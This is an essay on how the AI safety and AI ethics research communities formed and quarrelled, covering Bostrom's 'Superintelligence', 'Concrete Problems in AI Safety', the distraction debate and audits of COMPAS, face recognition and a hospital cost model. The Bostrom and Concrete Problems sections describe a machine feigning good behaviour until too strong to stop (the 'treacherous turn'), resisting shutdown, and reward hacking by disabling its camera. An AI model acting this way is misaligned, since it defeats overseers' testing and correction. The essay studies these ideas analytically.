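Leading AI researchers took up the question formally in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on the field's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, counting the two chairs. They included Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later argued publicly against worrying about superintelligence. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Moravec were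 not on the list.

Public anxiety was one reason for the panel. In the terms of reference, the AAAI asked its members to address the "myths and potential realities" of people's fears. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

One of the panel's three subgroups considered the pace of AI and the loss of control, another considered shorter-term challenges, and the third considered ethical and legal issues. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The first subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, and refocusing attention on "actionable,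 shorter-term challenges". It also noted that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked a wide range of more ordinary problems and opportunities. This is an early form of the distraction argument, though it was a complaint about the public rather than other researchers.

Horvitz and Selman gave little reason for the scepticism. They mentioned that AI scientists were open about finding their progress somewhat disappointing. This is a reason to expect superintelligence to arrive late, but it does not show that it would be safe. The interim report contains no answer to Omohundro's argument. The panel did favour research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely one was.

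The shorter-term subgroup discussed privacy, cooperation between people and machines, programs that explain their reasoning, and criminals who might use AI in malware. The third subgroup discussed who is liable when a system makes a harmful medical or military decision. Horvitz and Selman listed neither discrimination nor faulty data, two of the best-documented problems at the time, although the St George's case was 21 years old and lenders had been scoring borrowers by computer for decades. Their report was only a summary, so members may have raised both. Fear of takeover is a poor explanation for the omission, because these researchers thought takeover unlikely and wanted more attention for present problems.

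### A small community and a large audience

Few people worked on machine takeover full time. GiveWell (2011) interviewed the Singularity Institute that February and recorded four full-time employees, with salaries from $36,000 to about $80,000, and total expenses of around $500,000 a year. One supporter complained that the man interviewed had only run a visiting programme and knew little about the finances. But charity filings compiled by Civic Intelligence show total assets of $462,470 in 2010, which fits an organisation of about that size. In 2012 the institute was still looking for a bookkeeper, according to the *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*.

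The other main centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom directed. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts the two organisations' combined spending at $1.75 million in 2014 and says they did almost all of that year's AI safety work. By comparison, the Pentagon had planned to spend about $100 million a year on Strategic Computing in the 1980s. There seems to be no reliable count of the community's papers.

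A community this small could hardly have taken much money or staff from research on bias and data quality. It still influenced what students read, since by 2009 the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, described friendly AI.

The AAAI panel is the clearest case of established researchers paying attention to takeover, and even there the effect is ambiguous. One of its three subgroups spent its time on fears that the panel then judged unlikely, while the other two worked on nearer problems. But those fears were part of the reason for the panel, and without them the 25 researchers might never have met to discuss privacy or liability. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist". He thought that many researchers changed their minds about five years later, mainly because computer vision was finally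 starting to work.

Fiction reached far more people than any of these groups and gave the debate some of its standard examples. One was Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics from 1942, which forbid robots to harm people. Vinge used the laws to explain why built-in rules would fail, and the AAAI panel used them to describe research on controlling autonomous systems. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on the astronauts who plan to disconnect it, forty years before Omohundro explained why a machine might resist being switched off. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had been the first to encounter the problem, because they could no longer imagine a believable future beyond the arrival of superhuman minds.

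Fiction also made the subject easy to dismiss. Joy admitted that he had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and Brown and Duguid wrote of "Terminator-like fantasies" of robot armies. Horvitz and Selman blamed novels and films for encouraging fear of intelligent machines, and some of their panel thought a forthcoming film about the Singularity was adding to a sense of urgency among non-experts. If takeover stories displaced coverage of present-day harms anywhere in these years, it was probably in cinemas and the press. But the panel offered no survey or count of articles to support its view of the public, and without takeover stories, editors in 2000 might well have covered the dot-com crash rather than credit files.

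## Two research communities and their first quarrel, 2014–2021

Two groups of researchers organised in 2014, one around takeover and the other around unfair decisions by computers. In July Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length argument that machines could permanently take control from people. In December Solon Barocas of Princeton University and Moritz Hardt of IBM held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in *machine learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They held it in Montreal, at one of the field's main conferences.

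Both groups benefited from the same technical progress. From about 2012, *deep learning*, which trains large networks of simulated nerve cells, made programs much better at recognising images and speech. Baum (2018) wrote in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that this breakthrough made dramatic forecasts about AI seem more plausible and drew interest to AI already coming into use, for instance in medical diagnosis.

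The two subjects could have developed together. In "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a 2014 chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky began with the example of a bank whose learning program approves fewer and fewer Black applicants for mortgages, although nobody has told it their race. They suggested that the program might be using applicants' addresses, a loophole that American credit rules had also left open in the 1970s. But they soon moved on to superintelligence, which was the only subject of Bostrom's book.

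### Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with Omohundro's account of subgoals and added several steps of his own. In outline, he argued as follows:

1. A machine can combine great intelligence with almost any final goal. Understanding people does not make it care about them.
2. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to keep running, protect its goal and acquire resources.
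3. Once machines do most of the work of improving machines, capability may rise so fast that nobody can stop the first project to get there.
4. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that includes everything people value. A machine told to make people smile could paralyse their faces into permanent smiles.
5. Tests may not reveal a bad goal, because a clever machine that has one will do better by behaving well until it is too strong to stop. Bostrom called the moment when it drops the pretence the *treacherous turn*.
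6. Unless people solve the problem of control beforehand, the likely result is therefore an existential catastrophe.

Good had not explained why each machine's improvements should be larger than the last. Bostrom made the question more precise with a formula. In it, the speed at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, which he called *optimisation power*, divided by how hard it is to improve, which he called *recalcitrance*.

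Suppose researchers supply 10 units of effort a month and recalcitrance is 5. The system gains 2 points a month. When it reaches 100 points, it takes over the work and supplies one unit of effort a month for each point it has. If recalcitrance stays at 5, the system gains 20 points in the first month, 24 in the next, and more each month after that. But if improvement gets harder as the system gets better, so that recalcitrance is 6 at 120 points, the system gains only 20 points in the second month as well. Bostrom thought rapid growth more likely than slow, but nobody had measured recalcitrance, so the formula could not be used to test his view.

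His conclusion depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks each is 70 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion only about 17 per cent likely. That is still very high for a risk of human extinction, so a reader could doubt every premise and still want more research.

The fifth premise also makes the argument hard to test. A machine that behaves well in every trial may be safe, or it may be waiting to act differently, and researchers cannot tell which from its behaviour alone. Those who wanted to run experiments needed a version of the problem they could study in existing programs.

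The book reached many more people than the Singularity Institute had. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* described it as the most detailed argument for one particular risk from AI, but did not endorse all of it.

### The 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In 2014 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others started a charity called the Future of Life Institute. In the first days of 2015 it brought AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence together in Puerto Rico. On 12 January it published an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The first 150 or so signatories included Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the textbook authors Russell and Norvig.

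The letter was deliberately broad. An accompanying twelve-page list of research priorities covered driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and unemployment as well as an intelligence explosion. It divided technical work into four problems: *verification* (whether engineers built what they specified), *validity* (whether they specified the right thing), *security* (how to keep out attackers) and *control* (whether people can correct a system that turns out to be wrong). All four arise with a driverless car, though Bostrom's readers were most worried about control.

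Etzioni signed the letter although he thought the press was giving AI a bad name by dwelling on its dangers. His case shows that a person could support it without fearing takeover, so the long list of signatories is poor evidence of how many AI researchers feared takeover.

Musk gave the institute $10 million a few days later. In July it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, using his money and a contribution from Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. The two main organisations working on the risk of machine takeover had spent $1.75 million in 2014. The grants ran for up to three years, so they added less than $7 million a year, but they gave university computer scientists a reason to work on the subject.

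In June 2016 Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They restated the worry about control as engineering problems and used the example of a cleaning robot to explain them.

The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which is a *negative side effect*. If it earns a reward whenever it sees no dirt, it might switch off its camera, which is *reward hacking*. People cannot check everything it throws away, so it must learn from occasional advice how to tell rubbish from a mislaid phone, a problem the paper calls *scalable oversight*. *Safe exploration* means trying new ways to mop without putting a wet mop into an electric socket. A robot that learned its job in offices may do something dangerous in a factory, which is the problem of *distributional shift*.

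The vase example shows why these problems are difficult. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for crossing the room and loses one for every second it takes. Going straight through the vase takes four seconds and leaves 6 points, while the detour takes seven seconds and leaves 3. A 5-point penalty for breaking the vase makes the detour better, but the designer must think of every other breakable object too. A general penalty for changing anything in the room would protect them all, but the robot might then leave the dirt alone or stop people from moving their own furniture.

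Distributional shift also covers many cases of bias. A program trained on photographs of white faces may do poorly on other faces, much as a robot trained only in offices may do poorly elsewhere. Amodei and Olah's team mentioned fairness and privacy as related problems but left them to others.

According to Baum, Amodei said in an interview that the problems mattered for both near-term and long-term AI, and that people from both camps had praised the paper. Amodei was describing the reception of his own work, but the paper did give AI researchers experiments they could run without having an opinion about superintelligence. None of its five problems was the treacherous turn, so an engineer could make progress with cleaning robots and still not know whether a much cleverer machine was hiding something.

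### How the two communities differed

Barocas, Hardt and others held the fairness workshop every year, and in 2018 it grew into a separate conference in New York. By 2021 the conference was an annual meeting of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, and was called FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency.

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker of Google organised the AI Now symposium with the White House in July 2016. According to Crawford's list of publications, Barocas helped write the symposium's report, which went to the White House science office. Crawford and Whittaker opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017.

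| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Philosophers, physicists, technology entrepreneurs and some AI researchers | Computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists, some of them at technology companies |
| Main disciplines | Philosophy, mathematics, machine learning | Machine learning, law, sociology, media studies |
| Early funders | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy | Universities, technology companies, charitable foundations |
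| Main venues | Online forums, invited meetings, workshops at AI conferences | The fairness workshops, then FAccT, as well as law journals |

The two communities overlapped somewhat. Google employed both Amodei and Whittaker, and from 2018 a conference on AI, ethics and society accepted papers from both communities. But an AI safety researcher could go years without meeting a lawyer who worked on discrimination.

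Baum traced the split to different starting points. Many people in AI safety began with the belief that future lives count as much as present ones, then looked for whatever might affect the most lives. AI was one of several candidates, including nuclear war and climate change. People in the other camp began with existing AI systems and asked how those systems affected society. Baum found it ironic that the principle of equality that makes people oppose racial bias can also lead someone to set that problem aside in favour of much larger numbers of people in the future.

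By Baum's account, their work on superintelligence therefore competed with work on nuclear war and climate change, not with research on fairness.

### The first accusations

In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to do anything productive about them now. He noted that machine translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than people, so he thought human-level AI would need quite different methods.

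Ng was arguing mainly about timing. He worried more about jobs, which he expected machines to replace faster than industrialisation had replaced farm work. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to committees on killer robots as long as he did not have to join one. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) later reported him making a distraction argument of his own, that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of job losses.

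People in AI safety objected that Ng's comparison assumed its own conclusion. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Ng had chosen a problem that would obviously be absurd to work on, since nobody had yet reached Mars. Russell later compared the situation instead to a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Russell's comparison fits better if companies are already trying to build the machine in question, as several were by then. Ng's evidence from translation is also weaker now, because later programs translate very well after learning from even more text.

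Others disputed Ng's suggestion that people who understood the technology weren't worried. The blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed researchers who were, such as David McAllester of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. A 2016 survey of people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences gives a better idea of what most researchers thought. About 70 per cent thought that Russell's argument for the danger pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 per cent placed it among the most important in the field.

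Crawford made the best-known early version of the distraction argument in a June 2016 New York Times article, *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*. She wrote that warnings by Musk, Bostrom and others had attracted millions of dollars and led to many conferences. She called this hand-wringing "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples included photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas and a program for predicting reoffending that made more damaging mistakes about Black defendants. She argued that mislabelled photographs were fundamentally "a data problem", because a program that learned mostly from white faces would have trouble with others.

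She also offered an explanation for the imbalance. In a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she observed that the people speaking most loudly about superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might be the biggest threat. This may well explain why rich donors chose the subject, since a biased sentencing program was unlikely to be used on them. It does not show that the donors were wrong about the risk, which would affect poorer people at least as much.

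Crawford was right about the millions of dollars, but she did not show that the money would otherwise have gone to research on discrimination. In January 2017, half a year after her article, several foundations and private donors announced a $27 million fund for work on the ethics and governance of AI, mostly on present and near-future problems. The publicity about superintelligence had not deterred these donors, and it may have helped to interest them.

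### Crawford and Calo in *Nature*

In October 2016 Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a fuller case in *Nature*. They argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI without any agreed way to measure its lasting effects on people. According to the article's summary, fear of future AI was distracting researchers from these risks.

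Crawford and Calo described three existing responses and found none sufficient. Companies fixed problems after a public outcry, as Google did with its photo software. Designers consulted the people who would use a system, an approach that owed much to Friedman and Nissenbaum, but they usually assumed that someone would build it. Philosophers discussed thought experiments. Crawford and Calo criticised two of these, the machine that destroys humanity and the driverless car that must choose whom to kill. They thought the second helped little with wider questions, such as whether the money for such cars would be better spent on public transport.

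Crawford and Calo proposed *social-systems analysis*, which studies how a system affects everyone involved, from the first idea to regulation. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care, so few of them appeared in its data as needing further care. The records were accurate, but the program had no information about why these patients had done well. The researchers found the error before anyone used the program on patients, although Crawford and Calo wrote that it told doctors to send patients with asthma home, which sounds as if a hospital had acted on the advice.

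The asthma example supports Crawford and Calo's proposal, because someone who knew the hospital's routine would have expected the error. It doesn't support their claim about distraction, because nobody overlooked the asthma patients as a result of worrying about superintelligence. They suggested a different cause themselves when they noted that even researchers who dismissed the singularity were keen to put fairly untested systems into hospitals and courts. That enthusiasm seems a better explanation for careless use than a few philosophers' fears about superintelligence.

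Crawford and Calo also had thin evidence for a shift in attention. They said that hypothetical situations had dominated public debate, but gave no count of articles. The opposite may have been true in government. They had helped organise four White House workshops on AI that year, and Baum cites a report that many speakers there stressed short-term concerns over long-term ones.

Etzioni, meanwhile, attacked the forecasts. In September 2016 he published a survey of leading AI researchers, reporting that 92.5 per cent of the 80 who answered thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. But most of them had ticked "more than 25 years", and some may have had thirty years in mind. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the danger comes from using a machine more intelligent than the people who set its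 objectives, a problem that Wiener had stated in 1960 and nobody had solved. FHI, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, noted that Dafoe and Russell had found Etzioni's results similar to those of an earlier survey that Bostrom had helped to run. Etzioni apologised for his article in a response that the magazine printed below theirs.

### Three proposals for peace

During this exchange, Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two sides had more in common than they thought. A military drone that kills civilians while pursuing terrorists and a stock-trading superintelligence that attacks people would both cause harm as a side effect of some other goal, so research on side effects would help with both.

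In his longer paper, Baum called the two sides *presentists* and *futurists* and proposed a different division, between *societalists*, who want AI to benefit society, whichever effects concern them most, and *intellectualists*, who want to build it for its own sake. He also rewrote Crawford's opening paragraph to name celebration of AI as an intellectual triumph, instead of fear of superintelligence, as the distraction from real harms.

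Baum recommended making it normal for AI researchers to care about social effects, working on technical problems that matter for any AI, and bringing more AI expertise into government. He would often start with present-day issues because researchers and officials already cared about them, and he hoped that some people who began there would later care about future generations. An ethics researcher might object that this treats present-day harms partly as a way to recruit people for another cause. Baum's new division also leaves open how societalists should spend a limited budget, which was a large part of the quarrel.

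Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran two research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two research programmes needed each other, though neither had to change. Present policies and collaborations could affect the far future, so people concerned with that future had reason to care about them. People working on present problems could in turn use the long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning.

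The first half of this exchange is easier to accept, because regulators who learn to inspect hiring programs may be better prepared to inspect something more dangerous. It is less obvious what a lawyer whose client was wrongly refused a loan would gain from a forecast about 2050. The argument also depends on whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect, which people disputed, and anyone who thought it a fantasy had no use for plans to deal with it.

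Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked for less agreement than either earlier proposal. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same decision for different reasons and leave those differences unsettled. Such agreements suit cases where the underlying dispute will probably not end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one example, since countries with very different beliefs accepted the same list of rights.

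Suppose a legislator proposes a bill requiring companies to have outside experts test powerful AI systems before releasing them. One supporter wants the experts to look for discrimination, and another wants them to look for signs that a system would resist correction. Baum would ask both to see themselves as working for the good of society, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would ask each to recognise the value of the other's research. Stix and Maas would ask only that both vote for the bill, even if their reasons differ.

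They suggested four subjects for such agreements: publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and hidden attempts to influence what people think. One side might fear that companies would manipulate people in this last way today, while the other might fear that some future government would use the same methods to make its values permanent.

Stix and Maas supported their case with three historical examples. Scientists opposed to missile defence had kept to a common position and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting it. Biologists had set shared standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. By contrast, a bitter public dispute had divided nanotechnology researchers in 2003 and may have reduced their influence. Three selected cases are weak evidence that unity produces good policy, and the missile treaty also suited both governments that signed it.

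Stix and Maas acknowledged the drawbacks. An agreement may collapse when circumstances change because the parties never settled how far it extended. A hurried compromise can also cut short a discussion that would have led to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague phrase, such as "responsible AI", that commits nobody to anything. In the example of outside testing, the two supporters could disagree if the testers had time for only one of their concerns.

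None of the three proposals ended the quarrel. Researchers do not seem to have adopted Baum's names for the new factions, and the two communities still rarely wrote papers together. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argued for abandoning the old division, but it returned in a harsher form in 2023. The proposals gave neither side much reason to stop arguing, since researchers who depend on grants and publicity can gain from showing that their own problem is the urgent one.

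Agreement on particular policies has lasted best. As an example of cooperation, Stix and Maas cited the Future of Life Institute, which was already campaigning against autonomous weapons alongside human rights groups. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) brought together people who expected superhuman AI within a few years and people who expected AI to spread slowly, like earlier technologies. The two groups still disagreed about the future, but both supported independent audits, more openness from developers and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own.

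## Measured bias and faulty data in deployed systems since 2016

When Crawford called fear of superintelligence a distraction in June 2016, one of her examples was COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had published an investigation of the program in May. Northpointe, the company that developed it, rejected the findings. Both organisations' calculations were correct, but they defined a fair score differently.

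### COMPAS and two definitions of a fair score

ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters matched the scores to public records and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above 4 as higher risk. These were the results for the two largest groups:

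| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica stressed the results for defendants who had no new arrest. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants in this group as higher risk (45 per cent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). This share is the *false positive rate*. The *false negative rate*, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated as lower risk, was 48 per cent for white defendants and 28 per cent for Black defendants.

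Northpointe compared defendants by score, because a judge sees the score but does not yet know who will reoffend. Among defendants rated higher risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had a new arrest. This share, the *positive predictive value*, was similar for both groups, so a high score meant about the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica replied that the results looked very different to defendants whom the program had wrongly classified as future criminals.

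The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why the two findings went together. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) connected the measures in one equation:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, FNR is the false negative rate, and p is the *base rate*, the share of the group that has a new arrest. The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people, 1,000 × p have a new arrest, and the program flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people with no new arrest gives the FPR.

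The base rate in ProPublica's data was 51.4 per cent for Black defendants and 39.4 per cent for white defendants. Putting each group's figures into the equation gives:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, or 45 per cent
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235, or 23 per cent

Most of the difference in false positive rates comes from the base rates. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (61.4 per cent) and false negative rate (37.4 per cent) for each group as it had for all defendants together, the false positive rates would still have been 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. When base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have equal predictive values, false positive rates and false negative rates across groups.

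A court could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher cutoff for Black defendants. A Black defendant rated higher risk would then be more likely to reoffend than a white defendant with the same rating, a disparity Northpointe wanted to avoid. Better predictions would reduce the conflict, since a program that never wrongly flagged anyone would have a false positive rate of zero for every group. But only 61 per cent of COMPAS's higher-risk ratings were followed by a new arrest, and only 20 per cent of its predictions of violent crime were correct.

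Which standard matters more depends on what happens to people with high scores. If they go to jail before trial, the false positive rate measures how many people lose their freedom for a crime they would not have committed. If they get drug treatment or help finding work, a mistaken high score does much less harm. Broward County's use of COMPAS also fell short of Northpointe's standard, because women rated high risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating, 47.5 per cent against 61.2 per cent. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

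These figures measure arrests, and crime only indirectly. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, the base rates partly reflect policing. A program can then predict arrests accurately and still overstate how dangerous Black defendants are. The equation cannot be used to detect this, because every term in it uses the same arrest records.

ProPublica's own data had faults too. In a sample of 400 records, its reporters found that 3.75 per cent of the matches between scores and criminal records were wrong. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a larger problem. ProPublica had dropped people scored too recently to be followed for two years, but had kept those among them who had already been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and made the predictive values in the dispute too high. The false positive rates hardly changed,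 because they count only people who were not rearrested, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

### Face recognition after *Gender Shades*

Differences in base rates cannot excuse a program that recognises some people's faces less accurately. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces in photographs as male or female. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, and one of the three programs was Microsoft's.

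Existing test sets could hide high error rates on darker faces. According to *Gender Shades*, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one widely used set and 86.2 per cent of another. If a program gets 1 per cent of lighter faces and 20 per cent of darker faces wrong, its overall error on the second set is still less than 4 per cent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the photographs by sex and by a skin-type scale that dermatologists use. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women.

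The companies fixed much of this. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three programs in 2018, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the original study had not included, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that naming a company in a public audit made it act faster, although two rounds of tests cannot rule out other reasons.

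The improvement in commercial software did not reach everyone who used face recognition. In Britain, police compare photographs of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The program gives each possible match a similarity score and shows an analyst those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold produces more leads but also flags more innocent people. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* gives the results of National Physical Laboratory tests at one of the lower settings. The *false positive identification rate*, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match, was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4 per cent for Asian subjects, 5.5 per cent for Black subjects and 9.9 per cent for Black women.

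The government published these findings in December 2025, but officials had known about the bias for more than a year, according to documents described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police forces had successfully argued against a more accurate setting that would have reduced the bias, because it produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office has since bought an algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias.

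This delay, seven years after *Gender Shades*, arose because the police wanted more leads and the false ones mostly harmed other people. Neither ignorance nor worry about superintelligence explains it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that known wrongful arrests after false matches have mostly involved people who are not white. It also describes a white woman in Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. More accurate software would make such matches rarer, but police who treat a match as proof can still jail the wrong person.

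### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

In October 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial program that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care, such as more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. The program did not use race as an input. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

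Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for extra care, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had selected patients by their health, the share who were Black would have risen from about 18 to 47 per cent.

The program's developer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, assuming that sicker people cost more. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had more trouble getting it. Suppose two people have the same heart disease, but one sees a specialist every month and the other cannot take time off work to go. The program correctly predicts lower bills for the second person, and the hospital then offers that person less help.

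Someone had chosen the wrong thing for the program to predict, much as Franglen had chosen the wrong thing to imitate at St George's. More data or more accurate data would not have solved this, because the bills were correct and the program predicted them about equally well for both groups. The case combined a badly specified objective, like that of Wiener's bottle factory, which would be familiar to AI safety researchers, with an old inequality in access to doctors, which would be familiar to AI ethics researchers.

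The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with Obermeyer's team on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84 per cent. The change is one of the clearest successes of research on algorithmic bias, but it is unclear how quickly hospitals adopted such changes or how many similar programs still use cost as a proxy for need.

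### Research on the data themselves

The health program had good data but a bad target, whereas many other systems have errors in the data itself. These errors can also mislead the researchers who build and compare the systems. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten of the most widely used test sets for machine learning. Their software flagged suspicious labels, and paid workers checked them. On average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. The error rate was about 6 per cent in ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which deep learning had established its reputation.

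A few wrong labels matter most when two programs have similar scores. If one program identifies 92 per cent of a test set correctly and another 91 per cent, errors in 6 per cent of the labels can easily determine which ranks higher. The three researchers found that a small network could outscore a larger one after they corrected the labels and gave slightly more weight to the difficult images. They published corrected versions of the test sets, so other researchers could fix the problem with fairly little effort.

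Faulty data is harder to repair outside laboratories. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people building AI for serious uses such as health care and farming in India, the United States and parts of Africa. In a 2021 paper they described *data cascades*, in which an early problem with data causes a series of later ones. For example, a team might train a program to detect crop disease on clean photographs, then use it on farms where dust covers the camera lenses. If the program misses a disease, the team may spend months adjusting it before checking the cameras.

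Ninety-two per cent of the people interviewed had experienced at least one cascade. The figure cannot be applied to the whole industry, because the researchers chose difficult, high-stakes projects. Their explanation probably applies more widely. Employers and journals rewarded people for building new models, while collecting and checking data brought little money or prestige. The paper's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", quotes one interviewee. This imbalance is within the study of present-day AI and had very little to do with fear of takeover.

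Gebru and six colleagues, including Crawford, had already proposed a partial remedy in 2018. Manufacturers of electronic components publish datasheets that give the temperature at which a part will fail, and "Datasheets for Datasets" proposed a similar document for data sets. The makers of a data set would record why they had collected it, whom it included, how they had labelled it, whether people had consented, and which uses to avoid. A datasheet for MacCormick's 1998 head-tracker would have shown that he had trained it to recognise skin from photographs of a few white people. It would not have improved the photographs, but a buyer could have decided not to use the program on people who were not white. Companies later adopted similar summaries for data sets and finished models, but these depend on the makers knowing what they have collected.

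### "Stochastic Parrots" and Gebru's departure from Google

*Language models* made such knowledge much harder to get. These programs learn from text to predict which words are likely to come next, and by 2020 the largest had learned from hundreds of billions of words, mostly from the web. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major wrote a paper about the risks, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who by then co-led Google's team on ethical AI.

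Bender and her colleagues began with the energy and money that training consumed, and noted that the people most exposed to climate change would benefit least from the models. They then argued that a huge collection of text is not necessarily a varied one. The developers of one well-known model had gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering could make the text even less varied, because a common method of removing pornography deleted every page containing a word from a fixed list, including pages where gay and transgender people discussed their own lives. Nobody could check billions of pages for such gaps afterwards, so the researchers wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

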